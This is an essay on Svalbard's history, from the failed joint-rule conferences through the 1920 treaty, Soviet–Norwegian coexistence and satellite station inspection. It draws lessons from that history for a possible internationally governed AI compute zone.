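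Courts were harder to design, because a court normally gets its authority from the state that owns the territory. The drafters relied instead on the authority that every state has over its own nationals abroad. Governments would pool this authority, and joint bodies would exercise it. Nielsen, an American delegate in 1914, wrote in *The Solution of the Spitsbergen Question* that the scheme included a comprehensive system of civil and criminal law and a procedure for conflicting land claims. He thought it rested on "many finely spun theories" and would have been difficult to run. One obvious gap is that a miner from a state outside the agreement might not have been under anyone's authority.

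The hardest question was who would sit on the commission. Jensen reports that Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Denmark had no significant objections to the 1910 draft, but Germany and the United States did. When a larger conference opened in Kristiania on 16 June 1914, Germany asked for a seat, and Russia and Sweden refused. The United States wanted a veto to protect American mining claims.

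Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, later described the deadlock to a closed session of the Norwegian parliament (Stortinget, 1919). The states left off the proposed three-power commission had said they would reserve a veto over its decisions. Norway replied that it would be better for all eight to govern than for three to govern and five to hold vetoes. (Ihlen counted eight powers, while Nielsen listed nine at the conference.) Under the arrangement Norway criticised, any of the five could have blocked a mining rule without having to deal with the consequences on the islands. A commission of eight could have decided by a majority of five, but only if its members gave up their vetoes, and the Americans were asking for one.

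The American mine owners Frederick Ayer and John Longyear suggested instead that an international corporation run the islands, with part of its stock for sale to the participating states, according to The Arctic Institute's *Non-State Actors in the Arctic* (2019). This would have avoided the argument over seats, but if votes had followed shares, as they usually do in a company, rich states could have bought control. Anyone who proposes that governments jointly own a company to train AI models will also have to decide whether votes should follow shares.

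The conference adjourned in late July 1914, and the delegates planned to meet again the following February. The war began within days.

Accounts differ on how close the conferences came to agreement. Arlov writes that the other states thoroughly rejected the three-power model, while Nielsen recalled that the conference had almost completed its treaty. Both could be right if the delegates had agreed on most of the rules but not on who would apply them. Rossi supports that reading, finding that the membership of the commission was a bigger obstacle than the idea of joint rule. The conferences show that strong states objected to a governing body they were not on, and that the states already on it did not want to let them in. They don't prove that joint rule is unworkable, because nobody tried it on Spitsbergen.

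A data centre that rival states built and guarded together would face the same problem. The United States and China could avoid a fight over seats by forming a board of two, but then every decision would need both votes, and other states with chips or large markets would probably ask to join. Delay would also do more harm than it did in 1914, because a ceiling on training compute would soon be out of date, while rules for coal mining could wait until the next conference.

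### Norway asks for sovereignty

The war changed who owned the mines. Longyear's company closed its operations in 1915, and Norwegian investors bought them the next year and founded Store Norske. Norway's prime minister, Gunnar Knudsen, personally pledged 150,000 kroner. The United States no longer had any mining property on Spitsbergen to protect. Its secretary of state, Robert Lansing, told the Norwegian envoy in Paris, Fredrik Wedel Jarlsberg, that he had always thought Norway should have the islands.

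In November 1918 the Norwegian parliament's foreign affairs committee backed sovereignty, and parliament debated it behind closed doors on 8 March 1919. Ihlen argued that one country could administer the islands better than several, and that Norway was the natural choice because of its location and its companies. He admitted that the plan was not very sensible from the treasury's point of view. Bernhard Hanssen, a member who sat on the board of one of the coalfields, said he had written off his whole investment in it. Another member, Rye Holmboe, listed what Norway would have to pay for, including courts, police, lighthouses and rescue expeditions, and noted that ships could reach the mines for at most four months a year.

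Francis Hagerup, who had led Norway's side in the pre-war talks, made the sharpest criticism. In a letter that Ihlen read out, he objected that Norway had invited the other powers to negotiate on the basis that nobody would own the islands, and could not drop that basis without their consent. He also warned that if one state alone were responsible for keeping order among the subjects of great powers, those powers would have an excuse to intervene whenever order broke down.

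Sweden had already protested in London. A Swedish diplomat suggested to Wedel Jarlsberg that Norway and Sweden could rule the islands together, and Wedel Jarlsberg replied that he would rather leave things as they were.

Norway put its case to the Paris Peace Conference on 10 April 1919. In a note, it blamed "insurmountable difficulties" for the failure of international administration and asked the powers to "return" the islands to Norway, a reference to the claims of earlier Norwegian kings. It offered two concessions at the outset, an international tribunal to decide property disputes and a clause in the agreement on the future control of the mines.

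### Mandate or sovereignty

In July 1919 the Paris Peace Conference set up a Spitsbergen Commission with one member each from the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan. The commission considered giving Norway either sovereignty, with guarantees for other states, or a mandate to govern as the agent of the new League of Nations. The victors were about to use mandates for Germany's former colonies, and a state holding a mandate would have to report to the League every year.

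Sweden and the Netherlands preferred a mandate. Two British diplomats played down the difference between a mandate and ownership. Sir Esmé Howard told Wedel Jarlsberg that a mandate could amount to ownership once Norway had accepted the conditions, and Lord Hardinge said that mandates would come to mean ownership in the long run.

The commission asked Norway for a draft treaty, but Norway had none. Store Norske had earlier set up a committee under the law professor Fredrik Stang to write a legal framework for mining on the islands, and Stang was in Paris. He, Wedel Jarlsberg and the French government lawyer Henri Fromageot wrote a draft in three days. Historians disagree about how much of it came from the company's text, and Arlov thinks Fromageot probably wrote the phrase "full and absolute sovereignty". The foreign ministry in Kristiania disliked the extensive rights the draft gave foreigners.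 Wedel Jarlsberg told the ministry that Norway had no hope of getting the islands without them, and the government accepted them on 6 August.

On 5 September the commission reported that it had unanimously chosen Norwegian sovereignty with guarantees. The Norwegian Government reproduces the commission's reasons, which were Norway's large interests on the islands, its proximity, and "the advantage of a definitive solution". According to the report, several powers and some of the commission's own members had proposed a mandate, so Jensen's claim that the commission never considered one seems too strong.

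The commission preferred a definitive solution to a League of Nations mandate. Under a mandate, Norway's annual reports to the League would have given other states a regular opportunity to question how it governed, and the treaty of 1920 contains nothing similar. The mandate may therefore be the better model for a compute zone, where outsiders would want to keep checking on the host. Norwegian sovereignty, however, did not depend on the League, which was gone by 1946, and the treaty is still in force.

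### What made agreement possible

The commission settled the question in less than two months, after three conferences had failed to do so. Several circumstances helped, and most would be hard to reproduce for AI.

Norway had earned a great deal of goodwill from the Allies. It was neutral in the war, but its merchant ships carried Allied supplies, and it lost about 900 of them, half the fleet, along with some 2,000 sailors. Rossi suggests that Clemenceau, the French prime minister, may also have hoped that a reward in the Arctic would head off Norwegian claims for compensation. The victors could grant Norway the islands without giving up any territory of their own. No possible host for AI compute has earned comparable goodwill from both Washington and Beijing. The two governments would also be putting their own chips under the host's authority, which is a much larger concession than granting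 Norway islands that none of the victors owned.

The absence of Germany and Russia mattered even more. They had taken opposite sides in the 1914 argument over seats, and neither was invited to Paris. In their separate peace of March 1918 they had agreed to have equal standing in any settlement on Spitsbergen, but Germany's defeat made that promise worthless. Russian exiles whom the Norwegians consulted did not object to Norwegian sovereignty. The AI equivalent would be a treaty without the United States and China, the two states with the most compute. Such a treaty might be easy to negotiate but would not cover most of the training that worries people.

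Norway later brought in the absent powers. The Soviet government protested against the treaty several times, then recognised Norwegian sovereignty in February 1924 and joined the treaty in 1935. Rossi describes this recognition as a trade in which Norway recognised the Soviet Union in return. The Norwegian Government emphasises that the Soviet note set no conditions, but the two governments could still have struck a bargain outside the text. Germany also accepted the treaty, and Norway spent a million kroner buying out German and British claims that conflicted with Norwegian ones.

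This suggests that a few states could found an AI zone and the largest powers could join later, when they need something from the founders. But Moscow badly wanted diplomatic recognition, whereas China or the United States could stay outside the zone and build at home. Joining late can also leave resentment. Russian writers still attribute the Soviet decision to join to a "condition of weakness", a phrase Rossi quotes, and a government that feels it signed under pressure may look for a way out once it is stronger.

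Side deals would transfer more easily than any other part of the 1919 settlement. Ihlen assured Denmark that Norway would make no difficulties over the Danish claim to Greenland, and Denmark agreed not to make any over Spitsbergen. Norwegian diplomats also hinted that Sweden should be content with the Åland Islands. Washington and Beijing have many concessions they could trade, including on tariffs and chip export controls. But the Greenland understanding was informal, and Norway later denied that Ihlen's assurance was binding. An international court ruled against Norway in 1933. A concession exchanged for inspection rights would have to be in the treaty itself, or at least in writing.

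The economic stakes in 1919 were small. The seven Norwegian coal companies had combined capital of about £1.05 million, according to figures from Norway's submission cited by Jones in *Spitsbergen Literature Lobby*. Even if prices have risen fiftyfold since then, that is less than a hundredth of the cost of a frontier cluster. Ihlen reported that the companies hoped to produce 500,000 to 600,000 tons a year within eight years, though Norway alone needed two to three million. Britain had mining companies on the islands and a vocal lobby for annexation, but the government did not press a claim, and according to The Arctic Institute it was far more interested in Germany's colonies. The great powers could be generous because they expected to lose little, but neither the United States nor China sees frontier AI as a small thing to give up.

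The mining companies on Spitsbergen needed a government to secure their claims, even if it taxed them. An AI company in Texas or Inner Mongolia already has legal title to its land, as well as courts and police. It would gain little from an international zone unless its own government required it to move there or the zone offered power or permits it could not get at home.

Finally, Norway was too weak to threaten anyone. A great power that held the islands could have used them as a naval station, and before the war Russia had sent a warship to Bear Island to forestall a German claim. Norway was unlikely to use Spitsbergen against Britain or the United States. A small host for AI compute would be reassuring for the same reason, but it might not stay weak. Seizing the coal mines would not have made Norway a great power, whereas a host that seized a frontier cluster or copied the model weights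 would hold something its guests regard as strategic, although it would still need foreign engineers and replacement chips to keep up. Hagerup's warning would also apply to a weak host, which might not dare to shut down an American or Chinese operator that refused to let inspectors in.

### Whether high stakes could help

This evidence suggests poor prospects for a compute zone, but low stakes were not enough to produce agreement on Spitsbergen either. The islands were worth even less to most governments in 1910 than in 1919, and the talks still took years, partly because nobody was under much pressure to finish them. Fear can create that pressure. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. If both Washington and Beijing came to believe that an unchecked AI race could end in a disaster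 neither could control, they might accept limits that look unrealistic today. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the two, relies on something like this change of view.

The nuclear example supports part of that argument. After 1963, each side kept its weapons on its own territory and could detect forbidden explosions with its own instruments. Neither had to place anything valuable under a third state's laws. High stakes also make cheating more rewarding, so the parties would want far more inspection than the drafters of 1920 thought necessary.

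Fear might therefore be enough to produce a limit on training, but not a zone like Spitsbergen. The victors of 1919 could leave the islands to Norway because they did not much mind how Norway ran them. Two governments that considered the training site vital to their survival would probably each demand a seat on its governing body and a veto, the demands that deadlocked the 1914 conference.

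## How states have behaved on Svalbard since 1925

The treaty opened Svalbard to companies from every member state, but most foreign companies soon left. From the early 1930s only Norwegian and Soviet companies ran permanent mines there, according to Moe and Jørgensen's *Russia's policy of presence in Svalbard* (2025). Other parties still have the right to come, and Poland runs a research station, but none of them has built a town. The history since 1925 is therefore mostly about how Norway, which governed Svalbard, shared it with the Soviet Union, its neighbour and Cold War opponent.

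### Mines that did not need to pay

The Soviet Union first came to Svalbard for coal. Railways from the south could not carry enough fuel to north-west Russia, so ships brought it from Svalbard. A Soviet state company bought out other owners and eventually ran three mining towns, Barentsburg, Grumant and Pyramiden. After the Second World War the coal lost its economic importance, but the islands' location mattered more because the Northern Fleet had to pass between Svalbard and mainland Norway to reach the Atlantic. Moscow subsidised the mines heavily and sent more people, even after Grumant closed in 1962. By the end of the 1980s about 2,500 Soviet citizens lived on Svalbard, alongside about 1,000 Norwegians.

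Norway's motives were similar. Mosebach (2026), in *Svalbard er norsk, men ikke som resten av Norge*, argues that both countries used coal to justify their settlements but that their aim was permanent presence. Both governments spent more on their mining towns than they earned from them. Fert-Malka and Bouffard (2017), in *The Unique Legal Status of an Arctic Archipelago*, likewise conclude that the Russian state cares less about profit than about asserting its right of access.

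After the Soviet Union collapsed, Moscow struggled to pay for its presence. The state coal company, Arktikugol, abandoned Pyramiden in 1998, and by 2006 only about 500 people lived in the Russian settlements. Russian auditors reported in 2005 that the company had misused state money and that Barentsburg's power plant might break down, which would force everyone to leave at once. A government commission then looked for businesses that could support themselves. Its chairman, Sergey Naryshkin, said in 2007 that under the treaty "we must conduct economic activities here". The treaty imposes no such duty, but he evidently thought a Russian town needed a commercial reason to exist.

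Until the pandemic, tourism earned more than coal in Barentsburg, a town that exists to run its coal mine. In 2023 Arktikugol announced that it would gradually cut mining to about 40,000 tons a year, enough to meet the town's own needs, mainly for its power station.

This history suggests that equal rights may not attract many users. More than 40 states have the right to open a mine on Svalbard, but only one besides Norway has kept one going. Training clusters cost far more than coal mines, so a compute zone could also end up with only the host and one or two state-backed rivals as tenants. Those tenants might stay even after the work became unprofitable, since a government could keep half-idle chips in the zone just to hold its place. The drafters would therefore have to decide whether a company that trains nothing may keep its share of the electricity.

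### The war and the demand of 1944

The treaty's military limits failed in the first major war after it came into force. Germany, a party to the treaty, occupied Norway in spring 1940. *The limits to Soviet influence* (Holtsmark, 1994) uses Soviet archives to show that diplomats in Moscow proposed that summer to occupy Svalbard with the Red Army for the rest of the war. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not back the proposal. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, the Allies evacuated the Norwegian and Soviet civilians. Both sides later put weather stations on the islands, and in September 1943 German warships shelled Longyearbyen and Barentsburg.

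A year later the Soviet Union, Norway's ally, tried to abolish the treaty. The Norwegian foreign minister, Trygve Lie, visited Moscow in November 1944, when Soviet troops had just entered northern Norway and Germany still held most of the country. Molotov told him that Norway should give Bear Island to the Soviet Union, cancel the treaty and govern the other islands with Moscow as a condominium. According to ArcticToday's *Russia on Svalbard*, Molotov wanted the two governments to settle the matter alone and present the other parties with the result.

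Holtsmark thinks Molotov decided to raise the subject only after reading a memorandum that reached him hours before the meeting. When Molotov said the treaty had been forced on Moscow, Lie pointed out that the Soviet Union had joined it voluntarily in 1935, and Molotov had to ask his staff why it had done so.

Norway responded on 9 April 1945 by proposing a declaration that would make the defence of Svalbard "the joint responsibility of Norway and the Soviet Union". The American ambassador, Osborne (1945), summarised the Norwegian papers in a telegram to Washington. Under the proposal, the two countries would have equal standing in military matters, and Norway would provide the permanent installations. The Norwegians called the 1920 neutralisation impracticable and agreed to negotiate about ending the treaty. They intended to consult some of the Allies and Sweden, but saw no need to consult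 states that had fought on the other side.

Molotov did not follow up seriously until the summer of 1946, apparently because he thought he had already secured the bases he wanted. By then relations between Moscow and the West were much worse. In January 1947 the Norwegian government made the Soviet request public. N.Z. Press Association's *TREATY REVISION SOUGHT* reported that the new foreign minister, Halvard Lange, denied that Moscow had asked for Bear Island, although Molotov had asked for it in 1944. The Norwegian parliament rejected joint militarisation in February. The Soviet Union soon began defending the treaty, which Molotov had wanted to cancel.

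The plan failed because Molotov was slow, the Cold War began and Norway's constitution gave parliament the final decision, not because anything in the treaty stopped it. A compute host with a powerful neighbour could come under the same pressure and offer a private deal at the expense of its other tenants. A treaty could make that harder by requiring every founding party to consent to any change in the military terms. Requiring a vote in the host's parliament would also help, if only by slowing a frightened government.

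### NATO and the airport

Norway joined NATO in 1949. After the alliance set up an integrated military command, the Soviet Union sent Norway a note in 1951 warning of consequences if NATO's area of responsibility included Svalbard. Soviet officials argued that Article 9 forbade any military use of the islands, and they protested against anything that looked militarily useful.

Norway kept the islands under NATO's guarantee but did less there militarily than it thought the treaty allowed. It still considers how often its forces visit, how long they stay and what kind of unit it sends. It does not admit foreign military aircraft or ships on military business. This restraint probably reassured Soviet officials more than legal arguments about the word "fortification" did, because they could observe the restraint.

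In the 1960s the Soviet Union proposed that it and Norway jointly run an airport at Longyearbyen. Norway built its own instead, and in 1971 it declared to the treaty parties that the airport "is to be reserved exclusively for civil aviation". The Norwegian Government calls this a self-imposed restriction, separate from the treaty. The purpose of a flight determines whether it is civil, so a military aircraft on a rescue mission may land. Moe and Jørgensen write that the airport opened only after Norway had given Moscow this assurance and accepted a permanent Soviet representative on the site.

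Norway owned and controlled Svalbard's airport but let the Soviet Union keep someone there who could see what landed. This is probably the closest Svalbard has come to international inspection of a sensitive facility. The Soviet towns also used the airport, so Moscow had a practical reason to want it to work. A compute host could similarly invite resident observers without waiting for all the parties to agree on a protocol. But the host could also withdraw this voluntary access, so a rival would be unwise to move its most valuable chips there on that basis.

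Other Cold War disputes also ended without fighting. UNIS (2019), the university centre in Longyearbyen, lists quarrels over oil exploration and a Soviet helicopter station, as well as a 1978 plane crash on the island of Hopen.

### How Norway keeps control

For decades Norway had very few officials on the islands, and the Soviet towns largely governed themselves. *Hybrid threats in high latitudes* (Myklebost, Bones and Nilsen, 2025) reports that the Soviet settlements mostly ignored Norway's road traffic law in the 1960s and its environmental rules in the 1970s. Soviet helicopters often landed in protected areas without telling the Norwegian governor. Norway tolerated much of this at first, but gradually expanded its administration from the 1960s.

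The Norwegian government now has several ways to influence life on Svalbard without openly favouring Norwegian businesses. Land ownership is the most powerful, because the state owns nearly all the land, including all of it in Longyearbyen, and decides whether to lease a site and for what purpose. The government describes land ownership, housing purchases and low taxes as instruments of its Svalbard policy.

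Norway also pursues its policy for the islands through state companies. The government owns the mining company Store Norske, Kings Bay in Ny-Ålesund, Bjørnøen and the university centre, and expects them all to support that policy as well as do their ordinary work. If coal mining ends, for instance, the state can keep Norwegians employed on Svalbard in research and services, which a private investor would have no particular reason to do.

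Local voting rules favour Norwegians more directly. Since 2022, foreigners have been able to vote for Longyearbyen's council only if they had lived in a mainland Norwegian municipality for the three years before they moved to Svalbard. A German guide who came straight from Berlin therefore has no vote, even after fifteen years in Longyearbyen. The government argues that many residents come directly from abroad and that those who run the community need to understand Norwegian policy. Norway can do this because the treaty's list of equal rights covers business and property but does not mention voting.

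Norway has also tightened its rules after unexpected Russian visits. In April 2015 Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister under a Western travel ban, arrived on Svalbard unannounced. Norway protested, then wrote rules that let the governor turn away people under such bans. Moscow called this a policy of deportation. A year later an aircraft carrying Chechen security personnel stopped at Longyearbyen on its way to a Russian camp near the North Pole. It had the necessary permits, but Norway afterwards demanded more advance information about passengers and cargo.

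Transport gives Norway still more influence. Svalbard requires no visa, but until 2025 Russians had to fly there through Oslo or Tromsø, and they needed a visa to pass through the mainland. After Norway stopped issuing tourist visas to Russians, only people connected with Arktikugol could get one, according to *Norway seizes Russia's Svalbard liner* (Nilsen, 2026). Other Russians still had a treaty right to enter Svalbard but no practical way to get there.

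None of these measures clearly breaks the treaty, and some are ordinary good administration. Together they mean that a foreign company has equal rights, but the host owns the land, runs the main institutions and controls the usual route in. A compute host could gain similar control through electricity and cooling water. It might admit every company on identical terms but repair some companies' power lines before others'. An equality clause for a compute zone should therefore cover utilities and transit as well as the right to do business.

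### The end of Norwegian coal and the arrest of a ship

Store Norske mined its last coal on 30 June 2025 and sealed the mine in May 2026. *Putin Orders Development of Russian Settlements on NATO Territory* (Percival, 2026) cites official figures showing that the population of the Russian towns, Barentsburg and Pyramiden, rose from 297 in January 2025 to 419 in July 2026. Over the same period, the population of the Norwegian towns, Longyearbyen and Ny-Ålesund, fell slightly, from 2,556 to 2,504. The Russian towns grew by 41 per cent, but they still have about a sixth as many people as the Norwegian ones, and fewer than they had in 2006.

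In June 2025 a Russian state-owned research ship, the *Professor Molchanov*, began carrying passengers directly from Murmansk to Barentsburg, which let them avoid mainland Norway and its visa requirements. Norwegian military intelligence concluded in February 2026 that regular visits by Russian ships were part of a plan to make Barentsburg less reliant on Norwegian supplies and transport, according to Arab News' *Norway says Russia, China seek to up presence on Svalbard*.

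On 2 September 2026 the governor seized a ship in Barentsburg. A Norwegian court had ordered its arrest at the request of Naftogaz, Ukraine's state energy company, which was looking for Russian property to seize, some of it on Svalbard. In 2023 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague had ordered Russia to pay Naftogaz about 4.2 billion dollars for assets the company had lost in Crimea, and Norway had recognised the award as enforceable.

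Arktikugol's lawyer suggested that the arrest might breach Article 3, the treaty's main equal-access clause. Andreas Østhagen, a researcher at the Fridtjof Nansen Institute in Norway, told Bye that an award enforceable in Norway is also enforceable on Svalbard. He seems to be right, because the arrest does not discriminate by nationality. A Norwegian shipowner who refused to pay a debt could lose a ship in the same way.

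Russia has a better argument outside the treaty. Alexei Chekunkov, the minister for the Arctic, called the ship sovereign property belonging to the state weather service, according to Pravda Severa's *Судно «Профессор Молчанов» из Архангельска арестовали на Шпицбергене* (2026). International law generally protects state property from creditors if it is used for government functions, but not if it is in commercial use. Russia's success would therefore depend largely on whether a court saw the *Professor Molchanov* as a research vessel or as a passenger ship chartered to a company.

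The court has not had to decide that yet. *Professor Molchanov to remain under arrest* (Zagore, 2026) reports that on 28 October it rejected Arktikugol's case because the company did not own the ship and its charter had expired. The court ordered Arktikugol to pay the Ukrainian side 2,882,000 kroner in costs, and noted that Russia itself could ask for the ship's release. By then Naftogaz had also obtained orders against a Russian tourist centre in Longyearbyen, 62 snowmobiles, 15 cars and five properties in Oslo.

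On 3 November the Russian foreign ministry summoned Norway's chargé d'affaires in Moscow. According to RIA Novosti's *Россия потребовала от Норвегии соблюдать договор о Шпицбергене* (2026), the ministry demanded that Norway respect the treaty's freedom of access and said the ship's arrest had made that freedom much harder to use. This is fair as a description of the practical effect, since most Russians had no other way to get to Barentsburg. But the treaty only requires Norway to let them in, not to shield the ship that brings them from its owner's creditors.

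In this case, a dispute over property in Crimea disrupted transport to a Russian town on Svalbard. Proposals for shared AI facilities could easily miss this kind of risk. A creditor with a similar award would find a state-owned AI cluster a much better target than snowmobiles. The treaty for a compute zone could protect chips from seizure over debts unrelated to the zone, and a cautious government would probably insist on that protection before sending any. But the host would then be sheltering the assets of states that refuse to pay what they owe, which its own courts and voters might find hard to accept.

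President Vladimir Putin signed a new Arctic strategy on 26 November. Percival reports that the decree calls for long-term development of the Russian settlements and of Arktikugol's other businesses, including tourism. It mentions no military construction there. The previous strategy referred to mutually beneficial cooperation with Norway on Svalbard, but the corresponding passage in the new one does not mention Norway. Dwayne Menezes, who runs a polar think tank, interprets the omission as a sign that Moscow now gives its presence on Svalbard priority over partnership with Norway. Norway's state secretary for foreign affairs said the plans matched what Russia had said before. The omission is weak evidence of new intentions, especially since the decree still refers to the treaty, on which Russia's rights depend.

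### Insurance for the host or a foothold for rivals

Supporters of the treaty regard its limits as protection for Norway. The Arctic Institute's *Greenland Today, Svalbard Tomorrow?*, by two legal scholars in Tromsø, calls them Norway's "best insurance". It argues that Russia, China and the other parties have real rights under the treaty and would put them at risk by attacking Norwegian sovereignty, so Norway gains by taking those rights seriously. Mosebach similarly thinks that military restraint has earned Norway political capital, which it would lose by testing how much the treaty allows.

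Russia and Norway have never fought over Svalbard, and their disputes have usually ended in diplomatic notes. The peace that people credit to the treaty dates only from 1945, however, and Soviet and Russian restraint since then may also have had other causes. Holtsmark found that in 1945 Soviet officials also wanted to move the border with mainland Norway westwards and keep bases on Bornholm, a Danish island that Soviet troops had occupied. Neither place had a treaty like Svalbard's, yet the leadership dropped the border plan in the winter of 1946 and withdrew the troops from Bornholm that April. Svalbard was the only one of the three places over which Molotov put his demands to the government concerned.

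The comparison is rough, since Svalbard also had Soviet mines and a different strategic value. Still, it suggests that Moscow's wish to avoid a clash with the West mattered more than the treaty. Because Svalbard is a single case, nobody can separate the treaty's effect from those of NATO, nuclear weapons and the islands' low economic value. The case does show that rivals can live under one sovereign without international inspectors, because Norwegians and Soviet citizens did so throughout the Cold War. We cannot know from it whether they would have managed this if the mines had produced something as valuable as frontier AI.

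Hodne (2026), in *Russian Lawfare in the High North*, argues that the treaty's equal access, military limits and lack of a procedure for settling disputes let Russia use the law to put pressure on Norway. For example, Rogozin used the right of entry during his visit to defy a travel ban, and when Norway objected, Moscow accused it of violating the treaty. Myklebost and colleagues see a consistent strategy going back to the Second World War, in which Moscow claims special rights and tries to settle matters bilaterally with Norway.

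Some of the evidence is weaker. The Chechen stopover was lawful, and if both lawful and unlawful visits count as pressure, it is hard to say what Russian conduct on Svalbard would count against the theory. Hodne also mentions damage in 2022 to one of the two undersea cables that connect the islands to the mainland, but nobody has established who was responsible, and a ship could cut a cable without having any rights under the treaty.

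Moe and Jørgensen found little sign of a coherent Russian plan. They describe poor coordination, tight budgets and a search for cheaper ways to keep a limited presence. Arktikugol had mining rights near Barentsburg but showed no interest in a new mine, which would have lost money from the start. Their article appeared in March 2025, before most of the recent growth and the new decree, so Russia may since have become more ambitious. But it has only a few hundred people in two towns, compared with 2,500 in the 1980s, and even that larger population never gave Moscow control of the islands.

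Norway is better able to enforce its rules on Svalbard in 2026 than it was in the 1960s. The governor, Lars Fause, said in November that his office had never had a greater presence in the Russian settlements, and the arrest of the ship shows that Norwegian courts can act in Barentsburg. But Svalbard still lacks a neutral body to decide whether Norway has applied its rules fairly. Hodne wants to add a dispute procedure without reopening the treaty, but Norway has little reason to agree because its own courts now decide these cases. The founders of a compute zone could include such a procedure in their treaty from the start.

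The Soviet foothold may also have helped reassure Moscow. Moe and Jørgensen assume that Moscow's main aim on Svalbard is to make sure nobody uses the islands militarily against Russia. With 2,500 citizens living there, the Soviet Union could see for itself that Norway was not building a naval base. That kind of reassurance works when the forbidden thing is large and visible, but living near an AI data centre would reveal much less.

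## Inspection of satellite stations on Svalbard

Inspection of satellite ground stations is the closest thing on Svalbard to inspection of AI training, because the stations pose a similar problem to data centres. Anyone in Longyearbyen can see the antennas on the mountain above the airport, but they look the same whether they serve a weather satellite or a spy satellite. The treaty forbids warlike use of the islands, so Norway decides which satellites the stations may contact and checks that they contact no others.

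### Why a station near the pole is valuable

Many satellites that photograph the Earth or measure its weather fly over both poles. Each orbit takes a little over an hour and a half, and the Earth turns underneath, so a station in southern Europe comes within range on only a few orbits a day. A station on Svalbard comes within range on all 14 daily orbits, according to the Norwegian Government's *Utkast til to forskrifter om etablering, drift og bruk av jordstasjon*, a consultation paper on new rules for the stations. Together with a Norwegian station in Antarctica, a Svalbard station allows 26 downloads a day, which cuts the average wait between downloads from about 103 minutes to 55. Fresher data helps both weather forecasters and navies looking for ships.

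The station near Longyearbyen, SvalSat, opened in 1997 and had about a hundred antennas by 2021. Kongsberg Satellite Services (KSAT), a joint venture between a Norwegian defence manufacturer and the Norwegian Space Centre, operates the station. Its customers include NASA and EUMETSAT, the European weather satellite organisation, according to *US, Turkish satellites denied access to Norway's Svalbard station over military purposes* (2022). In February 2026 the local council, Longyearbyen Lokalstyre, adopted its *Delplan for utvidelse av område for Svalsat på Platåberget* (2026), which makes room for more antennas and a solar park.

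Most of this equipment is dual-use. Commercial satellites now carry some sensors that only armed forces had until the mid-1990s, and satellites are so expensive to develop and launch that many serve both civilian and military users. *Pulling Latin America into China's Orbit*, a report by the US House Select Committee on China, points out that ground equipment for tracking and commanding civilian satellites works just as well for military ones.

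### The Soviet inspection of 1968

Norway first faced this problem in the 1960s, when the European Space Research Organisation wanted a station near Ny-Ålesund to communicate with its satellites. Norway and the organisation signed an agreement in December 1964. The following February, the Soviet Union protested that the station would violate Article 9, the treaty's military clause, and that it could gather intelligence. It also said Norway should have consulted Moscow first. Norway rejected all three objections, answering that the organisation was open and civilian and that Norwegian inspectors would make sure the station stayed peaceful.

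Norwegian officials disagreed privately about how much inspectors could find. The Defence Research Establishment thought regular inspections would leave little chance of military use, mainly because the station would have so little equipment. The intelligence service thought that the station could listen to Soviet satellites with the right additions, and that only a very competent inspector would notice. The government considered admitting Soviet inspectors but decided that this would set a precedent and weaken Norwegian sovereignty.

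Norway relied instead on controlling the station. A Norwegian civilian research council built and operated it and had to approve any additional equipment. From 1967, a chief inspector came from Oslo at least once a year, and the manager of the local coast radio station inspected the satellite station at least once a week. A compute zone could copy the rule on additional equipment, since an operator who needs approval for every new rack of chips cannot easily expand a cluster in secret.

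The Soviet Union was not satisfied. Its consul in Barentsburg came to inspect the site in June 1965, and a few weeks later a Soviet helicopter hit a mast there and crashed. Norway refused a Soviet demand for permanent inspectors, but on 28 August 1968 the two governments agreed on a single two-day Soviet inspection. The Soviet Union last protested in April 1969. The station closed in 1974 because the organisation's newer satellites flew in orbits the station could not serve.

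The timing suggests that the inspection helped, though the Soviet Union may also have grown tired of protesting about a station that was already running. Norway had found a way to reassure its rival without recognising a right to inspect. But inspectors can learn little from a single visit about what an operator will install the following year. This limitation mattered less for a small station with two antennas than it would for an AI data centre, where the operator replaces the chips every few years and can change the software overnight.

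### A permit for every satellite

Norway's present rules date from 21 April 2017. Before then, the governor of Svalbard supervised the stations but had no expertise in satellites, and so relied on the Defence Research Establishment and the Norwegian Communications Authority, Nkom. The consultation paper proposed putting Nkom in charge and giving it two more full-time staff and a budget increase of 2.5 million kroner a year, funded mostly by higher fees for the stations. Such a small increase in staff was feasible, even though the system checks every movement of a hundred antennas, because software does most of the checking.

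Nkom's *Tilsyn med satellittjordstasjoner på Svalbard og i Antarktis*, an inspection report published on 12 March 2026, describes the licensing rules. Each station needs a licence, and Nkom consults the justice ministry, the foreign ministry and the governor before granting one. The station also needs a separate permit for each satellite it contacts. Nkom writes a technical assessment of the satellite and sends it with the application to the two ministries. On the Norwegian mainland, by contrast, nobody needs a licence just to receive satellite signals, according to Nkom's guide for operators, *Satellite communication*. Even on Svalbard, ordinary television receivers and satellite broadband terminals are exempt.

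Stations may not exchange data with a satellite that has specifically military functions. The rules also limit military use of the downloaded data. Stations with movable antennas must log every satellite pass in which they send or receive data, along with the antenna's steering commands, and keep the records for at least two years.

Samferdselsdepartementet's *Utkast til forskrift om etablering, drift og bruk av jordstasjon for satellitt* (2015), the transport ministry's draft of the regulation, would also have let a station help any satellite in trouble, even a military one, without a permit, as long as it downloaded nothing from the satellite's instruments and told Nkom immediately. Nkom still provides a form for reporting such help, so the adopted rules seem to have kept some version of this exception.

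Under the draft, Nkom could fine operators, withdraw their licences or have the governor seal a station. It could also restrict a station's use for national security reasons without paying compensation. The consultation paper gives the example of a country that downloads data through Svalbard and then declares war. The host of an AI data centre zone would want a similar power, but it would worry the tenants. A company that loses its cluster halfway through a training run might have nowhere else to finish it, whereas a satellite owner who loses access to Svalbard can still download data through other stations, though less often.

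### How Nkom checks where an antenna pointed

The check works because a satellite in low orbit crosses the sky in roughly ten minutes, and a dish has to turn to follow it. The station's log records the dish's azimuth (compass bearing) and elevation (angle above the horizon), along with the time and the name of the satellite the dish was supposed to be following.

Stations send these logs to Nkom every day. Nkom then takes orbital data from Space-Track, an American government service that publishes the orbits of thousands of objects. The data for each satellite consists of two lines of numbers, which Nkom's software uses to calculate where the satellite was at a given time. The software then uses the station's position to convert this into the azimuth and elevation at which the satellite would have appeared from the station.

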